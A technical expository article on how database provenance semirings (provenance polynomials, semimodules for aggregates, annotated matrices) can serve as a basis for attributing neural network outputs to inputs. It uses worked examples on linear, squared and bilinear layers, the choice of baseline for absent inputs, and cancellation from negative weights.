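# Database provenance semirings as a formal basis for attributing neural network outputs

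## How databases trace an answer to its source rows, and what attribution asks of a neural network

Data provenance is information about where a piece of data came from and how a computation produced it. It is most exact in databases. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) attached a symbol to every stored row and carried the symbols through the computation, which gave each answer a polynomial such as 2r² + rs. The polynomial shows which rows the answer used, in which combinations, and how the answer would change if some of those rows were deleted.

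*Attribution* in a neural network is a similar but messier problem. It means working out how much each input, internal part or training example contributed to a particular output. A network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic, much of it addition and multiplication. The database algebra uses the same two operations, so its methods might carry over to networks. Whether they do depends on what the database theorems guarantee and assume, so this section covers those first.

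### Tables, queries and tokens

A relational database stores data in tables. Each row records one fact, each column holds one kind of value, and a query builds a new table from the stored ones. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) gives a toy example. One zoologist's table lists what animals eat, with rows (cat, mouse) and (cat, rat). A colleague's table lists animals' colours, with rows (mouse, gray), (mouse, red) and (rat, gray). A query that pairs each animal with the colours of its food returns two rows, (cat, gray) and (cat, red).

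Each stored row gets a token, a symbol that stands for that row alone: p and q for the two food rows, and r, s and t for the three colour rows. The answer (cat, gray) arises in two ways, from p together with r (the gray mice) or from q together with t (the gray rats). If multiplication stands for joint use and addition for alternative use, its annotation is pr + qt. The annotation of (cat, red) is just ps. If the colleague withdraws both mouse colour rows, we can update the answers without running the query again by setting r and s to 0. This turns pr + qt into qt, so (cat, gray) remains an answer because of the gray rats, and it turns ps into 0, so (cat, red) drops out.

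The record needs both operations to show whether losing a row matters. Tannen compares a record of joint use alone to a log. A log would list p, q, r and t as the rows behind (cat, gray), but it would not show whether losing r matters.

The same bookkeeping works for every query in the *positive relational algebra*, the part of the query language that never subtracts one table from another. Green and colleagues give a rule for each operation:

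- Union merges two tables. A row that occurs in both receives the sum of its two annotations.
- Projection drops some columns. Rows that become identical merge into one, and their annotations add up.
- Join glues a row of one table to a row of another wherever the two agree on their shared columns. The new row receives the product.
- Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition. It multiplies each annotation by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it does not.

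### The algebra behind the annotations

The annotations in these rules need not be symbols. They could be truth values, numbers or security clearances, as long as they form a *commutative semiring*, which is a set K with two operations, "plus" and "times", and two special elements, 0 and 1. Both operations give the same result in any order and any grouping. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Multiplication distributes over addition, so a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c. These are the only requirements, so a semiring need not have subtraction or division.

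A *K-relation* is a table whose rows are annotated with elements of K. Formally, it is a function that assigns an element of K to every possible row and assigns 0 to all but finitely many of them. A row with annotation 0 is absent from the table. An ordinary table is a K-relation over true and false. A table that may contain duplicates is a K-relation over the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, where a row's annotation is its number of copies.

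The standard example from Green and colleagues has three rows.

| A | B | C | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | p |
| d | b | e | r |
| f | g | e | s |

Their query joins the table with itself in two ways. The first branch joins columns A and B of one copy to columns B and C of another where B agrees. The second joins columns A and C of one copy to columns B and C of another where C agrees. The query then takes the union of the two branches and keeps only columns A and C.

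The answer (d, e) arises in both branches. In the first branch, (d, b) joins with (b, e). Both pairs come from row r, so this join contributes r·r. In the second branch, (d, e) from row r joins with the two pairs whose C value is e: (b, e) from row r and (g, e) from row s. These joins contribute r·r and r·s. The total is 2r² + rs. The same steps give (f, e) the annotation 2s² + rs.

In *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, Grädel and Tannen (2018) list the kinds of question such a record should answer: which inputs the computation used, whether different combinations of inputs lead to the same output, and in how many ways the output arises. The computation of (d, e) used r and s. Different combinations lead to (d, e), since r suffices alone and also combines with s. It arises in three ways, two of which use r twice.

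An answer's polynomial also gives the number of copies the query produces when the table contains duplicate rows. Suppose the table holds two copies of the first row, five of the second and one of the third. Evaluating 2r² + rs at r = 5 and s = 1 gives 50 + 5 = 55, which is the number of copies of (d, e) the query returns when run on this table. For (f, e), evaluating the polynomial and running the query both give 7.

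### What coarser records lose

Older provenance schemes recorded less information. The simplest, *lineage*, annotates an answer with the set of all rows that contributed to it. (The 2007 paper calls this set "why-provenance", a name that later work uses for a richer record.) The answers (d, e) and (f, e) both have lineage {r, s}. Deleting row s leaves (d, e) in place, because the term 2r² remains, but removes (f, e), because every term of 2s² + rs contains s. Lineage alone therefore cannot determine whether an answer survives the deletion of a row.

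*Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations* (Green, 2011) arranges the schemes between these extremes and runs the same query under each. Every record in the table below can be derived from the polynomial by discarding some of its information.

| Record | What it throws away | (d, e) | (f, e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance polynomials, N[X] | nothing | 2r² + rs | 2s² + rs |
| Boolean polynomials, B[X] | coefficients | r² + rs | s² + rs |
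| Trio(X), after a Stanford database project | exponents | 2r + rs | 2s + rs |
| Why-provenance, Why(X) | coefficients and exponents | {{r}, {r, s}} | {{s}, {r, s}} |
| Positive Boolean expressions, PosBool(X) | also every set that contains a smaller one | r | s |
| Lineage, Lin(X) | all grouping | {r, s} | {r, s} |

*Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) still uses these definitions of N[X], Trio(X) and Why(X).

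How much detail a user needs depends on what they want to predict. The one-letter expression r is enough to predict whether (d, e) survives a deletion, but not how many copies survive. Even the Trio expression 2r + rs, which drops only the exponents, gives 15 at r = 5 and s = 1, where the true count is 55. Because a neural network's outputs are numbers, the lossless record is the relevant starting point.

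Lineage's second weakness is that it mishandles absent rows. The 2007 version uses set union for both plus and times, and the empty set as both 0 and 1. Multiplying 0 by {r} therefore gives {r} instead of 0, so an absent row doesn't eliminate the answers that need it. Green fixes this by adding a separate zero that means "absent" and yields zero when multiplied by anything. Even with this fix, the two answers above still receive the same set.

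### Three results that make the framework principled

Three theorems in the 2007 paper are a reason to trust this annotation scheme more than the many others one could invent that give sensible results on small examples.

Database software constantly rearranges queries to make them faster, using identities such as "joining with a union is the same as joining with each part and uniting the results". Green and colleagues list the identities one would expect to still hold when rows carry annotations: union and join may proceed in any order and grouping, join distributes over union, and projections and selections commute with each other and with unions and joins where that makes sense. They prove that these identities hold, so that rearranging a query leaves the provenance record unchanged, if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring. For instance, the semiring's distributive law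 corresponds to the identity that join distributes over union.

The list leaves out the familiar identities that uniting a table with itself changes nothing and that joining a table with itself changes nothing. Both fail when duplicate rows are counted. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives an example of the consequence. One query returns a table unchanged. Another returns the same rows but first checks, redundantly, that the table has some row with the same first value. Suppose the table has rows (1, 2), (1, 3) and (4, 2), and the first two rows are labeled with the tokens t and u. The answer (1, 2) has the annotation t under the first query and t² + tu under the second. Provenance polynomials therefore describe a particular way of computing an answer, and two queries with identical outputs can have different polynomials. The same would have to be true of two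 networks that compute the same function by different arithmetic.

The second theorem is the commutation property, and most of what follows leans on it. A *homomorphism* is a map h from one semiring to another that preserves 0, 1, addition and multiplication: translating a sum gives the sum of the translations, and translating a product gives their product. Applying h to a table means applying it to each annotation. The theorem states that

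q(h(R)) = h(q(R))

for every positive query q and every table R if and only if h is a homomorphism. In words, translating the annotations before the query or after it gives the same result.

A positive query only adds and multiplies annotations, so a map that preserves every sum and product gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the query. Grädel and Tannen prove the corresponding statement for first-order logic by the same step-by-step argument and call it the "fundamental property". Conversely, when a map is not a homomorphism, a single ordinary query can show that the order matters. Squaring, for example, preserves 0, 1 and products but not sums. If a projection merges two rows with 2 and 3 copies into one, squaring first gives 4 + 9 = 13, while squaring afterwards gives 25.

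Deletion is a special case of this theorem. Removing row s from a table means changing its annotation to 0. The map that sends s to 0 and leaves every other token unchanged is a homomorphism from polynomials to polynomials. By the commutation property, running the query without row s gives the same annotations as running it with row s and then setting s to 0. The same holds for removing any set of rows, so one polynomial per answer gives the correct result for all 2ⁿ subsets of a table with n rows.

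The third theorem says that nothing is lost by working with symbols. Choose any commutative semiring K and any assignment of values in K to the tokens. There is then exactly one homomorphism from the polynomials to K that agrees with the assignment, and it is the obvious one: substitute the values and do the arithmetic in K. Combined with commutation, this means that evaluating a query with annotations in K always gives the same result as evaluating it once with tokens and substituting later. Every semiring semantics factors through the polynomials. Tannen's slogan for the practice is "Do it once and use it repeatedly". Three semirings account for much of the use:

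- The Boolean semiring has the values false and true, with "or" as plus and "and" as times, and determines whether an answer exists.
- The counting semiring has the whole numbers from 0 with ordinary arithmetic, and gives the number of ways in which an answer arises.
- The Viterbi semiring has the numbers from 0 to 1, with "take the larger" as plus and ordinary multiplication as times, and gives the confidence of the best single derivation.

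In the zoologists' example, Tannen assigns confidence 0.9 to both food rows and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8 to the three colour rows. In the Viterbi semiring, pr + qt evaluates to 0.72, the larger of 0.54 and 0.72, and ps evaluates to 0.09. In the counting semiring, with every token set to 1, the same two polynomials evaluate to 2 and 1.

### Cost and limits in a working database

The theorems carry over reasonably well to real software. *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) describes ProvSQL, an extension of PostgreSQL that does all its tracking in the polynomials. To specialise them, the user supplies a value for each token and definitions of plus and times, and the system evaluates the stored record with these. ProvSQL stores the polynomials as circuits, in which a sub-expression shared by many answers appears only once, because a polynomial written out as a sum of terms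 can be exponentially large.

In *ProvSQL*, Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) measured the overhead of provenance tracking on databases of several gigabytes. A query with tracking takes around two to three times as much computation as the plain query, though this varies by query. ProvSQL extends the database engine, whereas *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) obtains the polynomials by rewriting the query, so the method does not depend on one vendor's system.

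Predicting the effect of a given deletion takes one substitution, but the reverse problem, finding the smallest set of rows whose removal makes an answer disappear, can be much harder. Cheney and colleagues report a proof by Buneman and co-workers that it is NP-hard for queries that combine joins with projections or unions, which means that no known method solves all cases efficiently. Totals and averages fall outside the basic scheme, because a token on a row does not record how the number in that row entered a sum. Databases handle them with annotated values such as p⊗6, read as "6, if source p is present". All three theorems are about positive queries, and a query that subtracts one table from another needs more algebraic structure than a semiring provides.

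### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, its weights. The basic unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results together with a constant b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then applies a nonlinear function to z, commonly ReLU, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many such units side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance on a set of examples, and the weights then stay fixed while people use the network.

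Language models add an operation called attention. At each position in a text, an attention head scores how relevant the other positions are, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of information from those positions. Unlike the weights of an ordinary layer, these weights change with every input.

A weighted sum in a neural network adds and multiplies, much as projection and join do in a database query. But weights can be negative, ReLU compares a number with zero, and attention divides by a total. Semirings in general don't provide for any of these.

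### Three questions and one test

The question "Where did this output come from?" has at least three meanings for a neural network, which Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Feature attribution looks for the parts of the input that mattered for the output, such as pixels in an image or words in a prompt. Component attribution looks for the parts of the network that mattered, such as neurons, attention heads, layers or whole subnetworks. Data attribution looks for the training examples that shaped the behaviour. Each usually produces one score per input feature, component or training example. Zhang and colleagues argue that three research communities have been using much the same techniques under different names. These techniques are removing or altering something and observing the effect,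 computing derivatives, and fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour.

In provenance terms, the three questions differ in what is given a token. A method that assigns tokens to words cannot trace an output to training examples. A method that starts from the finished weights cannot recover which examples produced them, because the examples' tokens would have had to be tracked throughout training.

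Comparing such different methods requires a common test, and database theory suggests one. *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) defines Boolean provenance without algebra, by running the query on each subset of the rows and noting whether the answer appears. This definition works for any query, including those for which the semiring theorems fail. One of the paper's example queries selects cities with exactly one employee. New York has two, so it is not in the result, but deleting either employee's row makes it appear. No positive query behaves like this, but a network easily can, since removing an input with a negative weight may raise the output.

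The definition carries over to networks almost unchanged. Let f(S) be the network's output when only the sources in a set S are present. A provenance record passes the test if setting the tokens outside S to 0 and evaluating the rest gives f(S). This equality is a theorem for positive queries, but for a network it has to be established operation by operation, and where it fails one can still measure the size of the error. Zhang and colleagues describe the same kind of check, which they call counterfactual evaluation, as common to all three branches of attribution. It compares the scores with what actually happens when sources are removed. They also note that it often takes too much computation, so people fall back on human judgement or on indirect checks, such as whether the scores help to find mislabelled data. These alternatives are useful, but they don't test the database guarantee, which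 is about deletion, and a record that convinces a human can still mispredict every deletion.

Whether an input is "present" is harder to define for a neural network than for a database, where a missing row has one agreed meaning. A network that expects a thousand pixels must receive a thousand, so "removing" some of them means putting something else there. The Occlusion method, an early example that Zhang and colleagues describe, covers parts of the image with grey squares, but black or blurred patches might give different results. Components raise the same problem, because an experimenter can delete a neuron's output either by setting it to zero or by overwriting it with the value it had on another input. A record that passes under one choice may fail under the other, so any claim that a record passed has to specify the choice.

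Deleting a training example has a clear meaning, which is to remove it and retrain the network, but this can require too much computation. Deleting each of n examples in turn takes n training runs, and covering every subset would take 2ⁿ. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can produce different networks.

Removing one source at a time can miss sources that the answer depends on. Suppose a prompt states a person's birthplace in two sentences and the network can answer correctly from either. Removing one sentence changes nothing, so this method gives both a score of zero, even though removing both destroys the answer. Additive scores can't fit every case, because each sentence alone gives one correct answer and the two together also give one. Shapley values, which average a source's effect over all subsets, would give each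 sentence a half and so predict half an answer from one of them. If p and q represent whether each sentence is present, the Boolean expression p + q, read as "p or q", gives the correct result in all four cases.

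## Linear and multiplying layers, where the algebra carries over exactly

A network layer computes weighted sums, so the closest database operation is a query that adds up a column of numbers. Tokens on rows cannot describe the result of such a query. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) explain why in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, using a small salary table. Three employees of department d₁ earn 20, 10 and 15, and their rows carry the tokens p₁, p₂ and p₃. A query that lists the departments returns d₁ with the annotation p₁ + p₂ + p₃, and deleting the third employee correctly turns this into p₁ + p₂. A query that adds up the salaries returns 45, and deleting the third employee lowers the sum to 30 but leaves the row for d₁ in place. The row's annotation cannot express this change because it only records whether the row is present.

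### Labelling values instead of rows

One could keep the tokens on rows by listing every possible total in its own row. The row with total 45 gets the annotation p₁p₂p₃. The row with total 30 is correct only if the third employee is absent, so its annotation is p₁p₂p̂₃, where p̂ is 1 when p is 0 and 0 when p is 1. Three employees produce seven rows, one for each non-empty group that might remain, and n employees can produce 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty employees can produce more than a million rows for a single sum.

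The extra symbol p̂ also takes the scheme outside semirings, since it amounts to 1 − p. Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that no scheme with tokens on rows alone can avoid this. For example, if two rows have the values 10 and 20 and the tokens x and y, the possible answers for the maximum must include 10, because 10 is correct when the second row is missing. The annotation on 10 must therefore be true when only x is present and false when both tokens are. A polynomial built from plus and times can't do this, because adding a source never turns it from true to false. Sums have the same problem.

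Their solution is to attach the tokens to the numbers. The total becomes

p₁⊗20 + p₂⊗10 + p₃⊗15,

an expression with one term per row. Setting p₃ to 0 and the other tokens to 1 gives 30. If the tokens stand for numbers of copies, say 2, 3 and 1, the total is 40 + 30 + 15 = 85. One short expression replaces the whole list of possible totals.

For this to be more than notation, the symbol ⊗ needs rules. The numbers in a sum form a *commutative monoid*, which is a set with an addition and a zero. The tokens belong to a semiring K. A *K-semimodule* combines the two in the way a vector space combines vectors with scalars: one can add its elements w and multiply them by elements k of K, subject to these laws:

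- k(w + w′) = kw + kw′ and (k + k′)w = kw + k′w
- (k·k′)w = k(k′w)
- 1w = w, 0w = 0 and k0 = 0

The real numbers are not yet a semimodule over provenance polynomials, because "p times 20" is not a real number. The *tensor construction* adds what is missing. It starts from all pairs k⊗m of an annotation and a number, allows finite sums of them, and treats two sums as equal whenever the following rules make them so:

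- (k + k′)⊗m = k⊗m + k′⊗m
- k⊗(m + m′) = k⊗m + k⊗m′
- 0⊗m = 0 and k⊗0 = 0

An ordinary number m is written as 1⊗m, which means it is always present. Applying a map h to the annotations replaces every k⊗m with h(k)⊗m. With this definition, Amsterdamer and colleagues recover the commutation property for positive queries that end in a total, minimum or maximum. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* uses the same construction for totals in its rewritten queries.

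Some semirings can make different totals equal. If the annotations are only true and false, then true⊗4 = true⊗2 + true⊗2 = (true or true)⊗2 = true⊗2, so 4 and 2 become the same. Amsterdamer and colleagues show that this can't happen if the semiring has a homomorphism to the whole numbers. Provenance polynomials have one (set every token to 1), so they work with any kind of total. For sums of real numbers, an expression such as p⊗6 + q⊗(−4) is the polynomial 6p − 4q, with real coefficients, in a notation that keeps the sources and the numbers separate.

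### A linear layer with its inputs labelled

Take a neuron without an activation function, y = 2x₁ − x₂, and give it the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. With tokens p and q the inputs are p⊗3 and q⊗4. The weights are constants that multiply the numbers and leave the tokens alone, so

y = p⊗6 + q⊗(−4).

A neighbouring neuron v = x₁ + x₂ has the record p⊗3 + q⊗4. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes z = 3y − 2v + 5. The constant 5 depends on no input, so it enters as 1⊗5, and collecting terms gives

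z = p⊗12 + q⊗(−20) + 1⊗5.

The table below evaluates both records for every deletion. Running the network with a zero in place of each deleted input gives the same numbers.

| Inputs kept | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | −3 |
| x₁ only | 6 | 17 |
| x₂ only | −4 | −15 |
| neither | 0 | 5 |

Deleting x₂ raises y from 2 to 6. The increase comes from a negative number on the value side of ⊗, so the tokens never require subtraction.

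Adding linear layers changes the numbers in the record but not its form. Each output still has one number per input and one constant, and these n + 1 numbers exactly predict the output for all 2ⁿ possible deletions. An input's number is the same whichever other inputs are missing. A single score per input fully accounts for the output only in this case. The case is also fairly simple, since a single weighted sum could replace the whole stack, and its coefficients can be read directly.

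### Annotated matrices

So far, tokens have only been combined with constants. The semimodule can't represent the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the sources, because it has no product of two annotated values. *Fine-grained Provenance for Linear Algebra Operators* (Yan, Tannen and Ives, 2016) builds on the aggregate construction to define a K-semialgebra, roughly a semimodule whose elements can also be multiplied together, and uses it to carry annotations through matrix operations.

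Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, write p∗A for a matrix A with the annotation p and single out one law as crucial:

(p₁∗A₁)(p₂∗A₂) = (p₁·p₂)∗(A₁A₂).

The matrices multiply as usual, and the product of their tokens records that the result used both matrices. For 1×1 matrices, this is the rule for annotated numbers, (p⊗a)(q⊗b) = pq⊗ab. The ordinary laws of matrix algebra still hold, so one can rearrange an annotated calculation just like an unannotated one.

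A single token for a whole matrix would be too coarse for most attribution. Wu and colleagues, who use the method to follow training examples through gradient descent, split the data matrix into its rows. With two examples x₁ and x₂, each a row of numbers, the matrix becomes

X = p₁∗(x₁ on top, zeros below) + p₂∗(zeros on top, x₂ below).

Multiplying each row by a small helper matrix of zeros and ones produces the padded matrices. The helper matrix carries the annotation 1 because nobody needs to track it. Splitting the rows again in the same way would give every entry its own token. The algebra therefore works at any level of detail, and the person asking the question decides what counts as a source.

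Yan and colleagues investigate applications in matrix inversion and graph analysis. Inversion fits the semiring framework less well. The inverse of the 1×1 matrix 2p + 3q is 1/(2p + 3q), which is not a polynomial, and Wu and colleagues note that the framework has no division. When their own formulas divide by the number of examples, they write a fraction for convenience and replace the denominator with an ordinary integer once they know which examples remain.

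### A layer is a positive query

The match between layers and queries is more than an analogy. *On matrices and K-relations* (Brijder, Gyssens and Van den Bussche, 2019) starts from the fact that a matrix with entries in a semiring K is already a K-relation. Its two columns hold the row number and the column number, and the matrix entry annotates each pair.

Their running example has a matrix of courses taken by each student in each department, and a vector of course fees:

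| | CS | Math | Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fee | 300 | 250 | 330 |

To find what each student owes, a database would join the two tables on the department, which multiplies the annotations, and then project the department away, which adds the products. Alice owes 5·300 + 2·250 + 0·330 = 2000 and Bob owes 1840. Multiplying the matrix by the vector is exactly the same calculation, so matrix multiplication is a join followed by a projection.

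MATLANG is a small query language for matrices. In the version that Brijder and colleagues study, it has matrix multiplication, addition, entry-by-entry multiplication, transposition, an operation that produces a column of ones, and one that places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. They prove that, for a commutative semiring K, two kinds of query have exactly the same power:

- MATLANG expressions, and
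- positive relational algebra in which the stored tables and the answer have at most two columns and every intermediate table has at most three.

The limit of three is natural because multiplying a matrix with indices i and j by one with indices j and k involves three indices until the sum over j removes j. The limit does exclude some queries, such as testing whether a graph contains four nodes that are all connected to each other.

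*Expressive power of linear algebra query languages* (Geerts, Riveros and colleagues, 2020) removes the limit by adding loops that run once for each row or column index. If each pass may only add to a running result, the language is called sum-MATLANG and is equivalent to the positive relational algebra on tables of at most two columns, though intermediate tables may have more. If each pass may overwrite the result, the language can also invert matrices, and it corresponds to arithmetic circuits (networks of additions and multiplications) that compute polynomials whose degree grows no faster than a power of the matrix size.

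A linear layer Wx + b is one matrix multiplication and one addition, so by these equivalences it is a positive query. Annotated numbers form a commutative semiring, so the database theorems apply to the layer without new proofs, including the theorem that makes a single record valid for every deletion.

The equivalences also show where the algebra stops carrying over. MATLANG originally allowed any function on the individual entries of a matrix, but Brijder and colleagues restrict these functions to addition and multiplication. With arbitrary functions, the language can express operations outside the positive algebra. For example, applying "x and not y" to the entries of two true-or-false matrices subtracts one table from the other. ReLU also acts on individual entries and is neither addition nor multiplication.

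### Squares and joint terms

Multiplication of two input-dependent quantities stays on the safe side of that line. The simplest case is to square the neuron from before:

y² = (p⊗6 + q⊗(−4))² = p²⊗36 − pq⊗48 + q²⊗16.

With both inputs present, this is 36 − 48 + 16 = 4 = 2². Without x₂ it is 36, and without x₁ it is 16. All deletions are again correct, but the record now contains a term, −48, that belongs to neither input and disappears if either is deleted. Deleting x₂ therefore raises the output by 32, because it removes both the −48 and the 16 that x₂ contributes alone.

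The contribution of x₂ is no longer a single number. Removing x₂ raises the output by 32 if x₁ is present and lowers it by 16 if x₁ is absent. Any method that reports one score per input has to divide the −48 between x₁ and x₂ by some rule, and the algebra does not provide one.

The exponents matter less than the joint term. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing p² by p would not affect any deletion, and Wu and colleagues make that simplification when they only want to predict the effects of deletion. The exponents are needed for partial changes. Setting p to ½ halves x₁, and the full record then gives 9 − 24 + 16 = 1, which agrees with (2·1.5 − 4)² = 1. With p in place of p², the record would give 10.

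### Bilinear layers

Some networks use multiplication instead of an activation function in their feed-forward layers, also called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Sharkey (2023) with suggesting that bilinear layers would be easier to interpret. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that these layers perform competitively and proposes them as a drop-in replacement for current activation functions.

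The attraction for provenance is that output number k is simply a sum over pairs of inputs,

gₖ(x) = Σᵢⱼ Wₖᵢ Vₖⱼ xᵢ xⱼ.

The coefficients form a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, which in database terms is a table with three columns. Putting a token on each input gives an exact record in which every term has degree two, with no gate to decide whether a term counts. Suppose one entry of the layer multiplies the two neurons from earlier, y = 2x₁ − x₂ and v = x₁ + x₂. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4,

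yv = (p⊗6 + q⊗(−4))(p⊗3 + q⊗4) = p²⊗18 + pq⊗12 + q²⊗(−16),

which adds up to 14, gives 18 without x₂ and gives −16 without x₁. A ReLU layer has no such formula that is valid for all inputs at once.

With n inputs there are n(n + 1)/2 pairs, too many to read one by one, so Pearce and colleagues use eigendecomposition to interpret the weights. For one output, or one chosen combination of outputs, the coefficients form a symmetric matrix whose eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the input space. Expressed in these directions, the output has no joint terms and is a weighted sum of squares, one per direction. They find that a few directions account for most of the structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. *Weight-based Decomposition* also reports that training with noise and weight decay, which penalises large weights, makes the resulting features look more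 interpretable.

This amounts to labeling different things. In the example above, one can split the input (3, 4) into its parts along the two eigenvectors and label these s and t instead of p and q. The record is then approximately s²⊗27 + t²⊗(−13), with no joint term. However, deleting a token now removes a blend of x₁ and x₂, so the result shows the effect of that blend rather than of either input alone. The eigenvectors also differ from one output to the next, so the joint terms return when the same tokens are used for several outputs.

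A language model with bilinear layers still contains attention. The raw scores in an attention head are products of two linear functions of the text, so their records are also exact. But the function that converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 is not a polynomial.

### How the record grows with depth

Stacked bilinear layers multiply polynomials by polynomials. Each layer doubles the degree, so L layers produce terms in which up to 2ᴸ tokens appear together. The number of possible terms for one output grows accordingly. With 100 labelled inputs and no constants, the counts are:

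| Bilinear layers | Degree | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,050 |
| 2 | 4 | about 4.4 million |
| 3 | 8 | about 326 billion |

Ignoring exponents reduces the number of possible terms, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If p² counts as p, a term is a set of tokens, and n inputs have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. Twenty inputs reach that maximum, about a million terms, after five layers. The record may then need one coefficient for each group of inputs that could remain, which is as many as the rows that made row-level annotation of sums impractical.

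Linear layers avoid this growth only if the tokens are attached to the inputs. If each neuron also gets a token, to show which neurons mattered, every path through the network contributes its own product of tokens. A linear network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons each has 10 million paths to each output.

Databases avoid writing out large polynomials by storing them as circuits with shared parts, as ProvSQL does. The same method works for a bilinear network, whose circuit is the network itself with tokens at its inputs. This circuit is compact, but evaluating it for a given deletion takes as much work as rerunning the network without the deleted inputs. Databases save work because the circuit for one answer typically involves a small fraction of the stored rows, whereas in a dense network every input feeds into every output.

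The alternative is to keep less. Habashy, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Dual-Number Associative Arrays for One-Pass Provenance and Sensitivity*, carry a value together with k extra numbers, one per tracked source, through matrix products over any commutative semiring. Their multiplication rule is

(a, b)(c, d) = (ac, ad + cb),

where b and d are lists of k numbers. Products between two tracked sources count as zero, so the record never grows beyond k + 1 numbers. They tested the method on shortest paths, where "plus" picks the shorter route and "times" adds up lengths. There it determines exactly whether a given connection lies on some shortest route. On random graphs with 100,000 nodes and 32 tracked connections it took 0.30 seconds, compared with 0.99 for handling the connections one at a time and 0.21 for a method designed for shortest paths alone.

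In ordinary arithmetic, the discarded products are the joint terms. The neuron y has the value 2 and the extra numbers 6 and −4. Squaring it by the rule above gives the value 4 and the extra numbers 24 and −16. These extra numbers are the correct rates of change for small adjustments to the inputs, but they fail badly as predictions of deletion. By this method, removing x₁ should leave 4 − 24 = −20, which is impossible for a square, and the true result is 16.

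### What counts as an absent input

All the exact results above depend on the rule 0⊗m = 0, under which an absent source contributes nothing. For a network, this means that an absent input has the value zero.

For many inputs, however, zero is an ordinary value. A pixel with brightness 0 is black, and a black pixel may be strong evidence for something. If the data were shifted so that each input averages zero, zero represents a typical value instead. Setting the same token to 0 therefore makes the pixel black in one network and average in another.

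The algebra can accommodate any other baseline. To replace a missing input xᵢ by some value bᵢ, split it into a permanent part and a removable one:

xᵢ = 1⊗bᵢ + pᵢ⊗(xᵢ − bᵢ).

Suppose that in the running example a missing input has the value 1. Then x₁ = 1⊗1 + p⊗2 and x₂ = 1⊗1 + q⊗3, and the neuron becomes y = 1⊗1 + p⊗4 + q⊗(−3). It still equals 2 when both inputs are present. Its square now has a joint term of −24, half of what it was, and the deletions come out differently:

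| Inputs kept | y², missing inputs set to 0 | y², missing inputs set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 4 | 4 |
| x₁ only | 36 | 25 |
| x₂ only | 16 | 4 |
| neither | 0 | 1 |

Both columns are exact for the same network and input. Deleting x₁ quadruples the output under the zero baseline but doesn't change it under the other. From the second result alone, one would conclude that the output did not depend on x₁.

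The choice is even harder for text, because a language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and a list of zeros need not correspond to any word. Cutting the word out of the sentence is a more natural deletion, but it also moves every later word one place forward, which setting a single token to 0 does not do.

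## Negative weights and cancellation

The neuron y = 2x₁ − x₂ uses both inputs, but when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 6 their contributions cancel and it outputs 0, as it would if both inputs were absent. This cannot happen with positive queries, because the coefficients of a provenance polynomial are non-negative whole numbers, so the polynomial is 0 only if every term is 0. Badia, Kolaitis and Noguera (2025), in *Codd’s Theorem for Databases over Semirings*, call a semiring *zero-sum-free* if a + b = 0 only when a and b are both 0. The Boolean, counting and Viterbi semirings have this property, but the real numbers do not.

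In this example, the symbolic record p⊗6 + q⊗(−6) still contains both tokens and gives the correct output for every deletion. Cancellation within a single token, however, can remove that token from the record. Suppose x₁ = 3, with token p, reaches an output through two hidden neurons, one of which multiplies it by 2 and the other by −2. The record is p⊗6 + p⊗(−6) = p⊗0 = 0. This correctly predicts that deleting x₁ changes nothing, but it fails to show that the computation used x₁. If the hidden neurons carry their own tokens u and v, the record becomes pu⊗6 + pv⊗(−6), and setting only u to 0 leaves an output of −6.

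### No homomorphism from signed numbers

Reducing annotations to true or false, which works for database rows, is impossible for signed numbers. Suppose h were a homomorphism from the real numbers to the Booleans. It would have to send 0 to false and 1 to true, and turn addition into "or". Then

false = h(0) = h(1 + (−1)) = h(1) or h(−1) = true or h(−1) = true,

which is a contradiction whatever h(−1) is. For the counting semiring the same steps give 0 = 1 + h(−1), which no whole number from 0 upwards satisfies. For the Viterbi semiring they give 0 = max(1, h(−1)), and the right-hand side is at least 1. The argument rules out every zero-sum-free semiring in which 0 and 1 differ, including the provenance polynomials. Restricting the weights to integers doesn't help, because the proof uses only 1 and −1.

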